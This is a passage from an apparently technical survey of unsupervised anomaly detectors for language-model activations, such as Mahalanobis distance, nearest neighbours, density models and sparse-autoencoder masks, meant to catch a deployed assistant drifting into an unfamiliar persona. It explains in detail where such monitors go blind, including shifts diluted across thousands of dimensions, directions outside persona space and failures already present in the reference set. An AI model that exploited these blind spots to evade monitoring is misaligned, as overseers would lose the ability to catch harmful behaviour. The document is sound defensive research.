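Here *m* is the average variance, *I* is the identity matrix and *s* is a number between 0 and 1. With *s* = 0 the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and with *s* = 1 it is the Euclidean distance up to a scale factor. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates *s* from the data to minimise the expected squared error in the covariance matrix, and it gives a larger *s* when samples are scarce. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses this method when combining the scores of all the layers into one, which is much easier than estimating a covariance across thousands of entries. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses a simpler variant that adds the same small constant to the variance in every direction.

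Shrinkage has a drawback for persona detection, because it raises the variance in the directions where the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive. In the two-dimensional example, *m* is 50.5. Setting *s* to 0.1 raises the persona variance from 1 to 5.95, which cuts B's distance from 4 to 1.64, while A's distance only changes from 1 to 1.03. The Ledoit–Wolf value of *s* is designed to give a good covariance matrix, which doesn't guarantee a good persona detector.

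Another option is to discard the directions in which the reference set doesn't vary. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, did this for one of their scores because they had few samples relative to the number of entries. Discarding these directions makes the score computable, but the detector then misses any change along them, and an unfamiliar persona might cause such a change.

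### How thousands of directions hide a persona shift

Even with a perfectly estimated covariance, ordinary variation across many dimensions can hide a persona shift. With 4,096 independent directions, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance of a normal activation is the sum of 4,096 squared Gaussian numbers. This sum averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. A persona shift of 4 units along one direction, enough to make B a one-in-3,000 event in two dimensions, adds only 16 on average, less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

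In a 10-dimensional persona space, the squared distance of normal activations averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the same shift adds about 3.6 standard deviations. The last column below shows how many shifted activations a detector would catch with a threshold that flags 1% of normal ones.

| Directions measured | Average *d*² for normal activations | Standard deviation | Size of the shift in standard deviations | Shifted activations caught |
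|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the right one) | 1 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 92% |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 58% |
| 100 | 100 | 14.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 90.5 | 0.18 | 1.6% |

With all 4,096 directions, the detector does hardly better than flagging 1% of activations at random. The shift would have to be nearly 15 units for the detector to catch half of the shifted activations.

Real activations are not perfectly Gaussian, but their Mahalanobis distances seem roughly consistent with a Gaussian. Barkley and colleagues note that points from a standard Gaussian with *n* dimensions concentrate at a distance of about √*n* from the centre, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions. Feng and colleagues report typical Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100 for activations with a few thousand entries. Most of a typical score is therefore a baseline shared by all activations, whatever the persona.

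Ren and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions. Their anomalies differed from normal points in only one dimension, by 8 standard deviations. Anyone looking at that dimension alone could have separated the two groups by eye, but the Mahalanobis distance over all 1,024 dimensions had an AUROC of 0.83, as the arithmetic above predicts.

Projecting activations into persona space before measuring the distance recovers the lost sensitivity, but like the Assistant Axis, it misses shifts in directions it doesn't measure. A persona that moves the activation 20 units outside persona space gets an ordinary score. The full distance would detect this persona, since a shift of 20 adds 400 to the squared distance, or more than four standard deviations. One could run both detectors and divide the permitted false alarms between them, but this would still miss small shifts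 outside persona space, which may matter most for detecting unfamiliar personas.

### Subtracting a background

Relative Mahalanobis distance is an attempt to remove irrelevant variation without choosing directions by hand. It grew out of image classification. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed scoring an image by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest category mean. Ren and colleagues added a second Gaussian, fitted to all the training data with the categories ignored, and subtracted the distance to it:

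*relative score* = *d*²(category) − *d*²

The result is high when an activation is unusual for the category but not for the data in general.

A persona detector would use the default Assistant in place of the category and a broad sample of text as the background. Suppose that both Gaussians have the same mean and a spread of 10 along topic, but that the background has a persona spread of 5 because it includes many characters. Activation A then scores 1 − 1 = 0, so its topic no longer adds to its score. B scores 16 − 16/25 = 15.4 and keeps nearly all of its signal. If the two Gaussians also match along thousands of other directions, those directions cancel too, which removes the noise that hid the persona shift.

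However, the relative score depends on the background data. If the background contains only Assistant replies, its persona spread is also 1, and B scores 0. An unfamiliar persona can also move activations in a direction where the Assistant and background data have the same small spread. The two distances then cancel, however large the movement. In practice, the relative score is a projection onto the directions in which the two datasets differ, so it has the same kind of blind spot as persona space.

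The relative score often helped on the task it was designed for, detecting inputs from categories absent from training. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, it separated the two groups perfectly. With BERT, an early language model, it raised the AUROC for recognising requests outside a virtual assistant's intended uses from 0.755 to 0.920. After BERT was fine-tuned on the permitted requests, however, the relative score had no advantage, reaching 0.976 against 0.979 for the plain distance. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features that didn't help distinguish categories. This may also be why Feng and colleagues got better results from the activations of a trained guard model than from those of a model that was only pre-trained.

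Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to conversational models. They fitted a detector to ordinary requests for help and tested whether it could pick out harmful ones. Because the ordinary requests had no natural categories, they used a simplified relative distance, the full squared Mahalanobis distance minus its diagonal version. The detector's best AUROC was about 0.85. The experiment measured how unusual a request was and did not examine the model's persona.

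The simplified score omits the original's broad background, so it measures something different. In the example where topic and persona each match one entry, the full and diagonal distances are identical, so every activation scores 0, however strange its persona. After the 45-degree rotation, A scores −1.0 and B scores 15.7. The score responds to unusual combinations of entries, and whether a persona produces such a combination depends on its direction relative to the model's coordinates.

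Later reports were less favourable to the relative distance. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They fitted a detector to easy questions addressed to Alice and tested whether it could distinguish the two characters on hard ones. The simplified relative distance did slightly worse than the plain one, with an average AUROC of 0.90 against 0.94 for one common type of probe. They computed both distances on the outputs of one probe per layer rather than on raw activations, so there were few dimensions and less noise for a relative score to remove.

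Johnston and colleagues tried a version of the simplified score in preliminary experiments on similar two-character models, but dropped it because it performed poorly. They also tested something closer to the original idea, comparing each activation's likelihood under a Gaussian fitted to trusted data with its likelihood under one fitted to the unlabelled test data. In the model where they tested both methods, this likelihood comparison had an average AUROC of 0.828, against 0.816 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. This small gain required deployment data that already contained the anomalies.

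### Neighbours, local density and boundaries

The scores so far measure distance from the centre of a single cloud. Normal activations may instead form several clouds, such as one for coding and one for consoling people. Suppose these two are centred at −10 and +10 along some direction, each with a spread of 1. The overall mean is 0, so an activation there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though no normal activation lies there.

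The distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour avoids this. It keeps the whole reference set and scores a new activation by

*D*ₖ(*h*) = ‖*h* − *h*₍ₖ₎‖

where *h*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest reference activation. An activation halfway between the two clouds is far from all its neighbours and gets a high score. The method makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data, only that normal activations have other normal activations nearby.

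The *k*-th-nearest-neighbour distance can also handle the topic problem without a covariance matrix. With 5,000 Gaussian reference points in the two-dimensional example, A's tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.3 away, because plenty of normal replies share its topic, while B's is about 2 away. This works because 5,000 points fill two dimensions densely, but no realistic sample can fill thousands of dimensions that way. If normal activations have 4,096 independent directions of spread 1, the distance between two of them is typically about 90.5, give or take 1, and a persona shift of 4 adds only 0.09. Also, *k* examples of the same failure in the reference set are enough to make the next one look normal.

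A single threshold on neighbour distance also causes trouble when some kinds of normal reply are more varied than others. Suppose that neighbouring coding activations are about 0.1 apart and neighbouring therapy-like ones about 2 apart. A strange activation at a distance of 1 from the coding cloud has a lower score than an ordinary therapy-like one. The local outlier factor (LOF), introduced in 2000 by Markus Breunig and colleagues, corrects for this by comparing an activation's local density with that of its neighbours. It begins with a smoothed distance from *h* to a neighbour *x*:

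*reach*(*h*, *x*) = max(*D*ₖ(*x*), ‖*h* − *x*‖)

The local density of *h* is 1 divided by the average of this distance over its *k* nearest neighbours. Then

*LOF*(*h*) = (average local density of the neighbours of *h*) / (local density of *h*)

A value near 1 means the activation is about as crowded as its neighbours. The therapy-like activation scores about 1, and the one near the coding cloud scores about 10. LOF assumes that density changes gradually within a neighbourhood, so it is unreliable near the edge between a dense cloud and a sparse one. The choice of *k* can also change the ranking. LOF has the same difficulty with thousands of dimensions, because it uses the same distances.

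A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the reference set. With the usual Gaussian kernel, a function that measures similarity between two points, its anomaly score is

*ρ* − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ exp(−*γ* ‖*h* − *h*ᵢ‖²)

The sum runs over the reference activations *h*ᵢ. Training sets the offset *ρ* and the weights *w*ᵢ, most of which are usually zero. A positive score means that the activation is outside the boundary. The user chooses a parameter *ν*, which limits the share of reference activations left outside it. With *ν* = 0.01, at most 1% of them are outside, though the share of new normal activations outside can be higher.

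This method assumes that one scale, set by *γ*, suits the whole normal region. If *γ* is too large, the boundary breaks into small regions around individual reference activations, and nearly every new activation falls outside. If *γ* is too small, the boundary becomes smooth and encloses the gaps between clouds. Labelled failures would help in choosing *γ*, but they aren't available in the unsupervised setting.

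The choice between a global and a local score may matter less than these differences suggest. Johnston and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with LOF across many datasets and layers of their two-character models, and the two methods' performance correlated at 0.97. Barkley and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate local detector on unfamiliar images and texts. With activations from weaker models, the better method depended on the dataset, but the gap became negligible as the models improved. Both results suggest that a local score will often miss the same failures that Mahalanobis distance misses. Neither experiment involved an unfamiliar persona arising in ordinary use.

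### An early nearest-neighbour project on personas

Thee Ho, in a mentorship project supervised by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, proposed an early use of nearest neighbours to predict a model's behaviour, including any tendency to adopt a dangerous persona. Ho asked models from around 2024 whether they would say, for example, that it is important to be kind to others. These yes-or-no questions covered nine traits, including agreeableness, risk-seeking and political leanings.

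Ho predicted the answer to a new question by averaging the stored answers to the most similar questions, giving more weight to closer matches. Ho measured similarity either by the cosine between text embeddings from a separate model or by the cosine between the model's own layer 0 activations, averaged over the tokens of each question. Both measures gave useful predictions for ordinary questions, though the activations did worse than the embeddings.

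Ho then put the words "Hitler mode:" before every question, which substantially changed most models' answers. Stored answers to the ordinary questions now predicted the new answers poorly. The average similarity to the nearest stored question also fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7, which Ho took to mean that a distant nearest neighbour should lower confidence in a prediction. When the stored questions had the same prefix, layer-0 activations did identify the ones with similar answers.

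Ho measured the fall in similarity with text embeddings, not activations. The fall shows that the questions had changed, which was obvious from their first two words, but not that the method had detected an unfamiliar persona. The method that succeeded with activations needed stored examples of the altered persona, and averaged layer-0 activations probably reflect little more than which words a question contains. Ho left open whether later layers, where a persona would have had time to affect the computation, would work better.

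## Density models of activations

A deployed language model has several normal ways of behaving, such as fixing code, consoling people and playing a pirate on request. A single mean describes none of these well, and nearest-neighbour distances work poorly in thousands of dimensions. A density model instead estimates *p*(*h*), the probability per unit of volume around an activation *h* during normal operation. The usual anomaly score is −log *p*(*h*), using the natural logarithm. A single Gaussian gives the same ranking as Mahalanobis distance, but the models below can fit distributions with more complicated shapes.

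### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussian clouds:

*p*(*h*) = *π*₁ *N*(*h*; *μ*₁, *C*₁) + … + *π*ₖ *N*(*h*; *μ*ₖ, *C*ₖ)

Here *N*(*h*; *μ*, *C*) is the density of a Gaussian with mean *μ* and covariance *C*, and each weight *π* is the share of normal activations belonging to its cloud. The usual fitting procedure, expectation–maximisation, repeatedly divides each reference activation among the clouds according to how likely each cloud is to have produced it, then recomputes every cloud's weight, mean and covariance.

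In the earlier example, the coding cloud is at −10 and the consoling cloud is at +10, each with a spread of 1 and half the weight. An activation at the centre of either cloud scores 1.6. An activation halfway between them scores 50.9, although the Mahalanobis distance did not flag it.

For activations with 4,096 entries, the full covariance matrices of twenty Gaussians contain about 168 million distinct numbers. A model with fewer parameters gives each Gaussian a diagonal covariance, as Chen and colleagues did in one of their detectors of harmful content. Diagonal covariances ignore correlations between entries, but several Gaussians placed in a row can partly make up for this.

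The score depends on whether an activation fits some cloud in the mixture, and hardly at all on that cloud's weight. Suppose one cloud holds nearly all the normal data and an otherwise identical cloud holds a thousandth of it. An activation in the smaller cloud scores only log 1,000 = 6.9 higher than one at the same position in the larger cloud, while the scores of normal activations in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 45. If one in a thousand reference replies came from a possessive companion, and the mixture gave those replies their own cloud, the next such reply would therefore look normal. However, a person can read the replies in each cloud and delete a bad cloud.

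### Normalising flows

A normalising flow doesn't assume ellipsoidal clouds. It learns an invertible function *f* that turns normal activations into samples from a simple distribution *q*, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the original activation:

*p*(*h*) = *q*(*f*(*h*)) · |det(∂*f*/∂*h*)|

The determinant measures how much *f* stretches or shrinks the volume around *h*. For example, if *f* divides a single topic coordinate by 10, the determinant is 1/10, because the points end up ten times closer together along that coordinate.

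Training adjusts *f* to maximize log *p*(*h*) on the reference set. As *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out, this is hard to implement because the whole network must be invertible and its Jacobian determinant must be easy to compute. A common solution is a stack of coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of the entries unchanged and uses them to calculate a scale and a shift for the other half. The logarithm of the determinant is then the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

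A coupling layer can copy a topic coordinate and rescale a persona coordinate according to the topic. If the persona coordinate normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 in coding replies and 3 in therapy-like ones, a shift of 2 is 4 standard deviations in a coding reply but 0.67 in a therapy-like one. A single covariance matrix can't adjust the persona spread by topic. Johnston and colleagues fed the output of a flow to some of their detectors for two-character models.

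The determinant also adds an unwanted offset to the score. In the same example, a perfectly average therapy-like reply scores log(3/0.5) = 1.8 higher than a perfectly average coding reply. If 100 directions differed in this way, the gap would be 179, about four times the standard deviation of 45. The detector would then rank nearly every therapy-like reply as stranger than nearly every coding reply, regardless of the persona.

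### The Generative Latent Prior

Diffusion models learn a distribution by learning to remove noise, so the network doesn't have to be invertible. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) trains diffusion models on residual-stream activations and calls the result the Generative Latent Prior (GLP).

They used a variant called flow matching. Each training step takes a real activation *h*, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each entry, along with Gaussian noise *ε* and a number *t* between 0 and 1. It mixes the activation and the noise:

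*h*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *h* + *t* *ε*

The network receives *h*ₜ and *t*, and learns to predict *ε* − *h*, the direction from the activation to the noise, by minimizing squared error. To generate a new activation, one starts from pure noise at *t* = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted direction until *t* = 0.

To collect training data, Luo and colleagues ran a billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, through Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and recorded the middle layer's activations at nearly every token. The GLP models each token's activation separately. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, they trained GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. The longest run took 5.6 days on one GPU. The loss fell smoothly as training compute increased, and each 60-fold increase in compute halved the gap between the loss and its estimated floor.

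A check of the samples compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures the difference between two sets' means and covariances. A lower distance means the generated activations match the real ones more closely on these statistics.

| Activations compared with real ones | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
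| Samples from the best GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

Luo and colleagues describe the samples as nearly indistinguishable from real activations, and the two look alike in plots of the first two principal components. But for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the Fréchet distance between them is more than twice what sampling error alone would produce. The Fréchet distance also can't show whether the GLP has learned separate clouds, because samples from a single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score close to the best possible value.

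A second test is more convincing. The researchers mixed real activations half and half with noise, used the GLP to restore them, and put the results back into the language model. This raised the model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. On the chat-tuned version of the same Llama, the increases were 0.09 and 0.22, although the GLP was trained only on activations from the base model.

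Luo and colleagues used the GLP to repair steering and to read concepts from its internal units. Adding a large steering vector often makes a model's text incoherent, because it produces activations unlike any the model normally computes. Adding noise to these activations and then denoising them with the GLP brings them closer to realistic values. When the researchers used this step while steering the chat-tuned Llama towards three character traits, including evil, the model expressed the trait more strongly at the same level of fluency. For reading concepts, they tested the GLP's units on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks using the larger Llama. The best single unit had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the best Llama neuron. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models of proteins.

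No one appears to have tested the GLP as an anomaly detector. Luo and colleagues only suggest that a high loss might indicate unusual activations, since other researchers have used diffusion loss to measure how typical an image is.

Their steering experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would work for personas. Denoising moves an activation towards values that are probable under the GLP, but the evil trait survived. So activations that express an evil character are probably not very unusual under the GLP, which makes sense because web text contains many villains. A persona detector would presumably need a GLP trained on the Assistant's normal replies.

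### Why low probability is a poor definition of an anomaly

A standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions is densest at the origin, where the density is about *e*²⁰⁴⁸ times the density at a typical sample. But samples concentrate about 64 units from the origin because the region around it has so little volume. An activation at the origin would get the lowest possible anomaly score even though normal operation never produces one. A failure that removed most of the usual variation from the activations, as endless repetition of one phrase might, could therefore get a lower anomaly score than an ordinary reply.

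*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports a related problem with images. A normalising flow trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs and trucks, gave photographs of house numbers a much higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Two other kinds of density model did the same, but a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

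The problem remained when the researchers restricted the flow so that the determinant was the same for every image. The determinant had at first seemed responsible because it raised the likelihood of the house numbers and outweighed the other term in the formula.

### Typicality

In a follow-up, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that unfamiliar images can have a high density and still lie outside the region where normal samples occur. That region is the typical set. It consists of the points whose −log *p* is close to its average over normal data, *H*, so their test flags a batch of *M* points when

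| (1/*M*) Σᵢ −log *p*(*h*ᵢ) − *H* | > *ε*

This score is high when the density is either unusually low or unusually high. One can estimate the entropy *H* from the training data and choose the threshold *ε* using held-out normal data. For a single point under a standard Gaussian with *n* dimensions, the score is half the absolute difference between *n* and the point's squared distance from the origin. With *n* = 4,096, the origin scores 2,048 and an activation at a distance of 64 scores 0.

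The test can miss anomalies because it checks only the density. In the same Gaussian, an activation with 64 in its first entry and 0 everywhere else is 64 standard deviations out along one direction, but it passes because its distance from the origin is exactly 64.

Scoring a batch of activations together can help detect small persona shifts, since a persona often persists through a reply. In the earlier example, a shift of 4 along one of 4,096 directions raised the squared distance by only 0.18 standard deviations. Averaging the squared distance over 100 activations would raise that to 1.8 if the activations were independent. Activations within a single reply are correlated, so the increase would be smaller.

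The typicality test worked in several of the difficult image cases, though results for the same pair of datasets varied greatly between density models. In results that Barkley and colleagues collected from earlier work, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, the approximate likelihood from a diffusion model had an AUROC of 0.091, meaning that the house numbers nearly always had the higher likelihood. The typicality test, applied to a different density model, had an AUROC of 0.870 on the same pair, but only 0.548 when the anomalies came from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in other categories.

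Researchers disagree about whether typicality explains the original failure. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) reviews competing explanations and proposes one based on how many dimensions the data occupy. *Resultant* (2024) describes the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) object more generally, in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, that densities depend on the choice of coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information, so it shouldn't affect which points are anomalies. But it lowers density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it pushes them together. One can even choose coordinates in which every point has the same density, and then neither low density nor the typicality test can identify any anomalies, even with a perfect model of the distribution.

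This matters for activations because successive layers represent the same text in something like different coordinates, though each layer also mixes in information from other tokens. If a detector at layer 20 flags a reply and one at layer 40 doesn't, neither is necessarily a bad density model. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating explicitly what prior knowledge a detector relies on. In persona detection, that would include which directions or layers we expect to matter.

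### A typicality detector compared with Mahalanobis distance

The local detector that Barkley and colleagues compared with Mahalanobis distance, called ReSCOPED, applies typicality to the internal representations of pretrained models. It trains a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, on representations of normal inputs. This gives an estimate of the score function *s*(*h*), the gradient of log *p*(*h*), which points in the direction where density rises fastest. (This "score" is unrelated to the anomaly score.) The detector then computes

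*T*(*h*) = ‖*s*(*h*)‖² / *κ*(*h*)

where the curvature *κ*(*h*) measures how quickly the gradient changes around *h*. For a standard Gaussian with *n* dimensions, *s*(*h*) = −*h* and *κ*(*h*) = *n*, so *T*(*h*) = ‖*h*‖²/*n*. This is close to 1 for typical samples and 0 at the origin. Real representations aren't Gaussian, so ReSCOPED learns which values of *T* are normal and flags values that rarely occur, whether high or low.

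The comparison covered 59 combinations of pretrained model and task, only 8 of which involved language. The researchers left the pretrained models unchanged and fitted both detectors to unlabelled normal data. In the CLINC150 language task, the anomalies were requests outside the set that a virtual assistant was meant to handle. In the SST language task, the normal data were film reviews and the anomalies came from other text datasets. Both detectors averaged the activations over the input's tokens. The table gives the AUROCs.

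| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

Barkley and colleagues found that the gap between ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis distance narrows as models scale, but among the language results for the Qwen3 family, only SST supports this. There, the gap closed because ReSCOPED improved while Mahalanobis distance barely changed. On CLINC150, the two detectors were level even at the smallest Qwen3. The largest language model had only 4 billion parameters. The image results add some support. On a difficult test with ImageNet photographs, the gap in average AUROC shrank from 0.093 to 0.037 to 0.005 across three sizes of the vision model DINOv3, though ReSCOPED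 was ahead at the middle size.

For a persona detector, the comparison mainly suggests trying Mahalanobis distance first. ReSCOPED adds only about 5.4 milliseconds per request on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, but it gave no advantage there. It also needs a noise level, which the researchers chose by testing how well the detector separated house numbers from faces and then used for every task. Performance was best over a broad range of intermediate noise levels. Less noise left the detector sensitive to fine detail, and more noise erased useful structure. A persona shift might be easiest to detect at a different level, because these experiments all tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs, not the character of replies.

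### Conditioning on the request

Even a perfect density model of normal replies would treat a pirate's voice as normal in reply to any request if users sometimes ask for pirates. Suppose Assistant replies are centred at 0 along a persona direction, and requested role-play, which makes up 2% of normal traffic, is centred at 8, both with a spread of 1. If a user asks for tax advice and gets a reply at 8, its score (negative log density) under the mixture is 4.8. An Assistant reply 2.8 standard deviations from its mean gets the same score, and about one in 190 Assistant replies is at least that far out. A model of *p*(*h* | request), fitted to replies to requests that didn't ask for a character, would give the tax reply a score of 32.9. Conditioning on the request also accounts for much of the variation in topic, because the request usually determines the topic.

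*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) builds density models of this form, but for forecasting. The models use Qwen3.5 9B's activations while it reads a request to predict the average activation over its answer. They were trained on 500,000 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with four sampled answers to each. One model predicts a Gaussian whose mean, and optionally its overall width, depends on the request. Another uses flow matching and can represent more complicated distributions.

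The forecasts kept improving as the training data grew to the full 500,000 requests, and they carried over to two datasets that the models had not trained on. They also contained information about behaviour. The researchers trained probes on real answers to detect problem behaviours such as deception, then applied the probes to the forecast activations. With the simplest neural forecaster, which predicts only the mean, this identified the behaviours better than probing the request's activations directly, although some gains were small.

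He and Jiralerspong mention behavioural monitoring only as future work. A monitor could flag an answer if its activation was improbable under the forecast. One obstacle is that the forecasts are too wide. The Gaussian model's predicted variance was about 1.5 times the observed variance on familiar data and nearly twice on WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that elicit unexpected behaviour and so are the kind that matter for a persona monitor. Doubling the variance makes a shift of 4 standard deviations look like 2.8.

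Another approach is to split the activation instead of conditioning on the request. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to find mispronounced sounds in speech. They estimated the density of the relevant components given the remaining ones. The equivalent here would be the density of an activation's coordinates in persona space, given everything else in the activation. This leaves only a handful of dimensions to score, but it can still miss unfamiliar personas that persona space doesn't capture. Cao and colleagues also found that measures of how the flow moves a point worked better than the point's likelihood.

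The condition can also be a text description of the persona. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow-matching model on activations paired with short texts such as "Be helpful", using some data about traits like evil and sycophancy. To classify an activation, the method partly turns it into noise, rebuilds it under each candidate description, and chooses the description that gives the smallest error. The researchers tested this on toxic and non-toxic text. Because the method always chooses from a given list, it would assign an unfamiliar persona to the closest description, even if none fit well. One could instead rebuild every activation under a description of the default Assistant and flag large errors, which would require a threshold but no list of alternatives.

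Conditioning on the request has the same drawback as subtracting the predicted projection on the Assistant Axis. If the reference set shows the model becoming possessive whenever a lonely user confides in it, the density model will predict a possessive answer. To avoid this, the reference set would have to contain conversations with distressed users in which the model behaved well.

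## Sparse features and local clusters

A detector has fewer dimensions to measure in persona space, but researchers have to find the directions of that space by prompting the model to play known characters. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions from the activations alone. Chen and colleagues built two detectors on SAE features and compared them with Mahalanobis distance, Gaussian mixtures and other unsupervised scores. They tested the detectors on harmful content, so the results are only indirect evidence about personas.

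### Rewriting an activation as features

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a much longer vector *z*, and a decoder, which turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*:

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies these directions by their strengths and adds them up. Training minimises

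‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so most entries of *z* are zero. Ideally, each remaining feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Python code or sympathy.

Chen and colleagues' SAEs have 16,384 features, at least four times the number of entries in an activation vector. In the four models for which they report how many features are active, the average reply activates between 48 and 227.

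Chen and colleagues argue that a longer vector doesn't worsen the problem of too many dimensions, because of a property they call local sparsity. They take the idea from *Specialization after Generalization* (2025), which observed that an input and its neighbours largely share their active features. The set of features active anywhere in a neighbourhood of safe inputs should therefore be far smaller than 16,384. Coding replies would use one small set of features and consoling replies another, and a detector would only have to learn what is normal within each set.

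To test this, the researchers divided safe replies into clusters and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in each cluster's most frequently active features. The median count was 17.5 for gpt-oss 20B, 20 for Qwen3 8B, 22 for LLaMA3 8B, 36 for Qwen2 1.5B and 40.5 for Ministral 8B.

Comparing these numbers with 16,384 exaggerates the effect of clustering. Even without clusters, 90% of the variance across all features took only 78, 43 and 72 components in the first three models. Most SAE features are rarely active and contribute little variance. Still, if a persona shift of 4 standard deviations fell within 20 dimensions, it would raise the squared Mahalanobis distance by 2.5 of its own standard deviations, compared with 0.18 in 4,096 dimensions. But the shift could instead lie in the remaining 10% of the variance.

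### FreqMask-KM

The simpler of the two detectors, FreqMask-KM, works as follows.

1. Encode. Record the activation at the last token of each safe reply and convert it into SAE features.
2. Cluster. The k-means algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each reply to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its replies, and repeats. The researchers used between 50 and 200 clusters, depending on the model.
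3. Mask. Count how often each feature is active in the whole safe set, keep the most frequent ones (between 25 and 400) and ignore the rest.
4. Score. Find the centre *μ* nearest to the new reply, using all the features, then add up the differences over the features that the mask keeps:

*score* = Σ |*z*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ|

The mask is the same for every cluster, so the only local part of the score is the choice of centre.

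### LearnedMask-LoRA

LearnedMask-LoRA uses the same kind of clusters but learns a separate mask for each. Training looks for a small set of features that can reconstruct the cluster's safe activations. A second stage adds a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small correction to the SAE's weights, to improve the reconstruction within that cluster. To score a new activation, the detector encodes it, sets the features outside the cluster's mask to zero, decodes the result and measures the error:

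*score* = ‖*h* − *D*(*m* ⊙ *E*(*h*))‖

Here *E* and *D* are the cluster's adapted encoder and decoder, *m* is its mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The score is high when the features that suffice for normal replies can't account for the new one.

### Five features and two clusters

Suppose an SAE has five features: code, explanation, feelings, reassurance and devotion. The safe replies form a coding cluster centred at (6, 4, 0, 0, 0) and a consoling cluster centred at (0, 2, 5, 4, 0). Devotion is almost never active in these replies, so FreqMask-KM keeps the other four features. LearnedMask-LoRA keeps code and explanation for the coding cluster, and explanation, feelings and reassurance for the consoling cluster. For simplicity, the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the SAE reconstructs normal replies perfectly.

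| Reply | Feature strengths | Nearest cluster | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug fix | (5, 4, 0, 0, 0) | coding | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary comfort | (0, 1, 6, 4, 0) | consoling | 2 | 0 |
| Effusive comfort | (0, 0, 9, 8, 0) | consoling | 10 | 0 |
| Comfort with a vow of devotion | (0, 2, 5, 4, 6) | consoling | 0 | 6 |
| Comfort in a voice for which the SAE has no feature | (0, 2, 5, 4, 0), plus a shift of 6 outside the dictionary | consoling | 0 | 6 |

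FreqMask-KM detects familiar features at unusual strengths. It misses the vow of devotion because it discards features that are rare in normal replies, which might be the most important ones to watch for an unfamiliar persona. LearnedMask-LoRA catches both the vow and the voice that the SAE can't represent, but it misses the effusive reply because the permitted features reconstruct it perfectly at any strength. This difference is less clear with real SAEs, because their reconstructions always contain some error and a shift outside the dictionary usually changes some feature strengths too.

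### Results on six models

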